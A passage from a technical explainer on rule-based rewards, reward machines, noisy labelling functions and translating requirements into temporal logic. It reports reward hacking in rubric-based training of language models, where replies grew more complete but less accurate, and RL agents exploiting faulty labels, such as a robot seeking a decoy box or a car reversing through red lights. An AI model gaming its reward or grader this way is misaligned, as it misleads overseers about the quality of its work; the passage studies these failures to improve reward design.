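Training on constraints also harmed replies to ordinary prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of replies, the model with 8 billion parameters fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a general reward model to judge whether a reply answers the prompt. If a reply satisfied at least some constraints, it gained 1 point for a good quality score and lost 0.5 for a poor one. This brought AlpacaEval 2 back up to 31.6, but most of the improvement on new kinds of constraint was lost, with a score of 30% compared with 44.6% without the quality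 reward.

A rubric can also fail because of what it leaves out. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the medical model trained on a weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the reply should not bury the referral in text. The model trained with groups and failure clauses used 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

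*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found a similar reversal even with a strong grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A better grader cannot fix this, because the rubric rewarded completeness and did not cover these faults.

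### Why the exact algebra does not carry over

Writing a reply to a single prompt nearly meets the conditions of the Boolean task algebra. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, every finished reply can count as a goal, and an all-or-nothing reward has only two values.

The algebra is hard to apply to language models because it treats each possible reply as a goal that needs its own value. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Rubric training instead gives each reply a single number and uses it to adjust one network. It doesn't store separate values for "polite" and "under 200 words", so a developer can't combine them later by taking the smaller of the two.

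Different prompts also share no goals, since a good reply to a medical question is not a possible ending for a request for a poem. Training on one prompt may still help with another, but no theorem guarantees how well the model will handle a new combination of rules. Developers therefore have to train on many combinations and then test the model on others.

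## Deciding whether a proposition is true

Every method described so far, including reward formulas, reward machines and shields, depends on a labelling function, which determines whether a proposition such as "the robot is in the gallery" is true. A grader that checks whether a reply contains an apology is also a labelling function. Outside a simulator, the labelling function is usually a trained network, and it makes errors.

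Parac, Ardon and colleagues (*RM-VLM*, 2026) measured these errors for Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images. They asked it about one proposition at a time and showed it an example of each answer.

| Proposition | How often it is true | Correct answers | Correct when the answer is "yes" | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, all propositions | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
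| Robot scene, cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Robot scene, drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Robot scene, window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

For the window, the model did worse than always answering "no", which would have been right 63.9% of the time. These figures are for images and do not carry over to models that grade text, but they show that one model can be excellent on one criterion and useless on another. An engineer therefore has to measure the model's accuracy on each criterion separately.

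When a proposition is rarely true, many of an accurate sensor's positive reports can still be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office grid with coffee in 2 of its 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,000 random readings, the sensor correctly detects coffee about 183 times and gives about 98 false alarms, so when it reports coffee, it is right only 65% of the time.

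### One wrong label in an automaton

The automaton for "fetch coffee or mail, then go to the office" never returns from "carrying" to "empty-handed". Suppose the delivery robot starts in the storeroom with nothing, and its detector mistakes a brown box for coffee.

| Step | Room | Label | Correct memory state | Recorded memory state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storeroom | coffee (wrong) | Empty-handed | Carrying |
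| 2 | Lobby | none | Empty-handed | Carrying |
| 3 | Office | office | Empty-handed | Delivered, reward 1 |

The second and third labels are correct, but the robot still gets a reward for delivering nothing. A false detection of "decoration" would be just as permanent, because the automaton can't leave "failed" either. Failing to detect real coffee does less damage, since the robot can stay at the machine until the detector recognises it.

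If the box fools the detector every time, training teaches the robot to visit the box instead of the kitchen, because it earns its reward sooner that way.

Small error rates also add up over a run. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. Parac and colleagues flipped labels at random in a grid task where the agent had to visit six objects in a restricted order. Flipping 0.5% of the labels led to a wrong memory state in 15% of runs, and flipping 5% did so in 75%.

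### How errors combine across rules and operators

Suppose an agent has to keep 20 rules, and each fails in 1% of runs. The chance that all 20 hold depends on whether the failures tend to occur together. The three fuzzy AND operators described earlier happen to give the answers for three cases:

| Failures | Chance that all 20 rules hold | Matching fuzzy AND |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 80% | Łukasiewicz |
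| Independent | 82% | Product |
| Always in the same run | 99% | Minimum |

An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can guarantee only 80%. To guarantee 99%, the engineer would need each rule to fail in at most 0.05% of runs.

Detectors have two error rates, and the logical operators change them differently. Suppose each of two detectors gives a false alarm 1% of the time when its proposition is false, and misses it 5% of the time when it is true. If their errors are independent, the rates are:

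| Formula | Judged true when it is false | Judged false when it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% |
| NOT A | 5% | 1% |
| A AND B | 0.01% if both are false, 0.95% if one is | 9.75% |
| A OR B | 1.99% | 0.25% if both are true, 4.95% if one is |

NOT swaps the false-alarm and miss rates. If A is "gallery", the detector wrongly confirms "NOT gallery" in 5% of the cases where the robot is in the gallery. An engineer who tunes this detector to give fewer false alarms but more misses makes the rule less safe.

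Joining propositions with AND makes a true formula less likely to pass. With 20 criteria and the same detectors, a perfect reply would earn an all-or-nothing reward only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), but a reply that fails one criterion would earn it only 0.4% of the time. If the reward were instead the share of criteria detected as satisfied, the perfect reply would still average 0.95.

### Keeping a belief about the memory state

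An agent can allow for wrong labels by storing a belief, which gives a probability for each memory state. When the coffee sensor reports coffee, the agent records a 65% chance that it has coffee and a 35% chance that it still has none.

Treating every reading as new evidence, the obvious way to update a belief, can make an agent overconfident. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mining robot that has to bring gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. The robot gives one cell a 30% chance of containing gold. After it digs there once, its belief that it has gold is correctly 0.3. After a second dig in the same cell, the belief rises to 0.51, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7^k. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the chance is still 30%. Trained agents learned to dig in one place repeatedly.

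Accepting every label as certain caused a different problem in a driving task, where the agent often reversed through red lights to save time. Its camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed into a junction, and its single recorded memory state couldn't represent the possibility that it had run a red light.

Li and colleagues train a network to predict the memory state from the whole history, so it can learn which readings depend on each other. Agents using it did about as well as agents with true labels. In each of the three larger environments, they first trained the network on 2,000 episodes with correct labels and memory states. The network must be trained for a particular automaton, so a new task needs new training data.

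Parac and colleagues instead add knowledge about which labels can occur together. In their grid, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a detector that reports "red" without a shape has probably made a mistake. The belief that the agent has reached a red object then rises to only about 6%, compared with 84% when the detector reports "red" and "circle". The table shows success rates on the six-object task with randomly flipped labels.

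| Labels flipped | Labels accepted as correct | Belief, readings treated as independent | Belief with knowledge of possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

The simple belief did worse here than ignoring uncertainty. On a simulated robot with Gemma's labels, the better belief raised success at opening a drawer and a window from 59% to 98%, despite the poor window label. The automaton's physical preconditions, such as that a locked drawer can't be open, helped. Success at closing and locking both was only 53%, compared with 97% with true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same faulty labels, so the labels alone don't determine the result.

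This method requires an estimate of each detector's error rates, which takes some correctly labelled data. An estimate of half the true rate did no harm in the grid. An estimate of twice the true rate did little harm when 2% of labels were wrong, but reduced success to zero when 5% were.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* learns the automaton itself from noisy labels. It samples several plausible label sequences from each run and looks for a small automaton that explains most of them. The agent must know for certain whether each run ended in success, in failure or unfinished. When detections were right 80% of the time, the method worked on tasks that involved visiting up to three places in order, but did worse with four and very badly with five. At that accuracy, all five detections are right only 33% of the time, so few examples are free of errors.

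### Learning the labels from reward

An agent can also learn the labels without anyone marking which ones are correct. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train a labelling network and a policy on the same experience:

1. The agent receives a formula and camera-like images, and acts until the run ends. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent satisfied the formula, −1 if it violated it for good, and 0 otherwise.
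2. The labelling network assigns each image a probability for every proposition.
3. A differentiable version of the formula's automaton turns these probabilities into predicted rewards.
4. Training compares the predicted rewards with the real ones and adjusts the labelling network to reduce the difference.

Training on a single formula may not teach a network to label each proposition correctly. If the only task is "coffee or mail, then office", a network that confuses coffee with mail still predicts every reward correctly, and the mistake appears only when a task requires coffee alone. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Pannacci and colleagues reduce the risk by training on 10,000 formulas that use the propositions in different ways.

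The method was tested in a grid world and on a continuous plane with coloured zones. The table gives the average return, where 1 means the agent always succeeds.

| Task | Learned labels | True labels | Earlier method without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
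| Plane, several sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Plane, sequences with something to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

Agents performed almost as well with learned labels as with true labels in the grid, where the labelling network became accurate within the first 5% of training. In the last row, every agent failed, even with true labels. The learned labels were more than 95% accurate there, so the agents' difficulty was in controlling their movement.

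Something still has to determine whether the agent satisfied the formula in order to assign rewards. In these experiments, the simulator did this using the true labels. For a real robot, a person could judge whole runs, which is easier than labelling every image. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) also removes the need for a formula by learning both the automaton and its propositions from raw experience. This suits tasks that have a reward but no written rule, though it doesn't help a manager who has a particular rule in mind.

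### From ordinary sentences to formulas

Someone also has to write the formula, and language models can now do much of this. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and checked 450 translations by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Newer models have since replaced these three and may do better.

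The hardest requirement was a short one. It allowed manual override of an automatic setting except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini produced a formula that means "always, if the automatic setting is active and neither EMCON nor HERO holds, manual override is available at the next step". With the automatic setting active, there are four cases:

| EMCON or HERO | Manual override | Requirement | Formula |
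|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | available | kept | true |
| Neither | unavailable | broken | false |
| At least one | unavailable | kept | true |
| At least one | available | **broken** | **true** |

The formula covers the permission but omits the prohibition, which was the reason for mentioning EMCON and HERO. A correct translation also needs "if EMCON or HERO holds, manual override is NOT available". Across all six models, only 17% of translations of this requirement were correct. Yet every model always correctly translated another requirement, to keep retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, even though Newcomb and Ochoa had rated it hard. Its wording closely matched the "until" operator.

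Of the incorrect translations, 32 left out part of the requirement, 29 had a badly formulated proposition, and 23 could be true when the requirement was broken. Some had more than one fault.

Other tests give much lower figures. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements without seeing any examples. In one case it dropped an "until", so the formula no longer limited how long a calculation should apply. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the accuracy of a small open model, Mistral-7B, from 7.1% to 40.0% by restricting its output to valid grammar and showing it similar translations.

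Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a dedicated system on more than 200,000 requirements. Software automatically checked that each formula could be satisfied and was not true of every path. 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation. More than half therefore passed the check with a different meaning from the reference. A formula can pass this check even if an operator applies to the wrong part of it. For example, compare these two:

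- always (if the robot is carrying coffee, it is NOT in the gallery)
- if the robot is carrying coffee, always NOT gallery

The second formula tests for coffee only at the first step. If the robot starts empty-handed, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards.

These percentages are hard to compare because the tests count different things as correct. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement, while Quansah and Bonnah required equivalence to one reference formula. A reference formula can also be wrong, as *ReasonSTL* (2026) found for some in its own benchmark. Two correct formulas may use different names for the same proposition, so *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge translations that differ from the reference. Its accuracy figures therefore depend partly on that model's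 judgments.

Simple commands are easier. Parac and colleagues asked Gemma to write propositions and automata for 12 commands such as "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box". It succeeded in 114 of 120 attempts when it could build a separate automaton for each independent part of a command. When it had to write a single automaton, it failed every time on three robot tasks whose parts could be done in any order, even though it was given the propositions.

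### When a correct formula is still the wrong rule

A perfect translation with perfect labels can still miss what people wanted, because a relevant proposition may be missing. Suppose a pipe bursts and the lobby floor is wet. If no proposition describes water on the floor, the robot's rules apply to a wet lobby just as they do to a dry one, and better detectors for "lobby" and "gallery" would not help. Someone has to notice the missing proposition, which often happens only after something goes wrong.

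Vague words cause a different problem. "Always NOT harm" is easy to write, but the labelling function has to classify events as harmful or not. Knocking someone over might clearly count as harm, brushing against a visitor's coat probably doesn't, and blocking a corridor while a nurse hurries to a patient is harder to classify. A low threshold for "harm" would stop the robot constantly, while a high one would allow real injuries. The threshold therefore determines what the robot may do to people, since the formula is the same in both cases.

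Rules can also conflict in situations that their authors didn't consider. Take these two:

- Whenever the fire alarm sounds, go to the lobby and stay there.
- Whenever a visitor collapses, stay with the visitor.

Software that checks whether the rules can be satisfied finds no fault, because the robot can keep both on any day without an alarm. To find the conflict, an engineer has to check a specific case, such as the alarm sounding while a visitor lies in the gallery. The robot cannot keep both rules in that case, so people have to decide which comes first. They would probably write the decision as an exception, which is the kind of sentence the models translated worst.

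### Why write rules down at all?

Explicit rules make such faults easier to find and correct. Anyone who lists the four cases for the override requirement can see what is missing, and adding one clause fixes it. For people who don't read temporal logic, Newcomb and Ochoa recommend asking the model to explain its formula and using software that draws the formula as a timeline. Separate propositions also make it possible to see which part of a system is weak. In the measurements by Parac and colleagues, it is the window detector, which an engineer can replace without rewriting the rule.

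Breaking a task into propositions can also produce better behaviour. When Parac and colleagues asked Gemma only whether the whole task was complete and used its answer as the reward, agents visited three triangles in the right order 14% of the time. With separate propositions and an automaton, they always succeeded. The same change raised the success rate for putting a cube in a drawer from 2% to 87%.

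The objection to relying on explicit rules is that the system's behaviour may depend more on the parts people can't read. A manager can read "always NOT harm" but not the network that decides what harm is, so the formula may inspire more confidence than the system deserves. Training adds to the problem, because an agent rewarded through faulty labels can learn to seek out the faults, like the robot with its brown box.

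An explicit rule therefore helps more when people can check its propositions independently. Anyone can compare a payment with a €500 limit, so a rule about payments is nearly as trustworthy as it looks. For a rule about harm, people would have to test the labelling function on many cases, including ones they disagree about, before they could predict much about the robot's behaviour from the formula.
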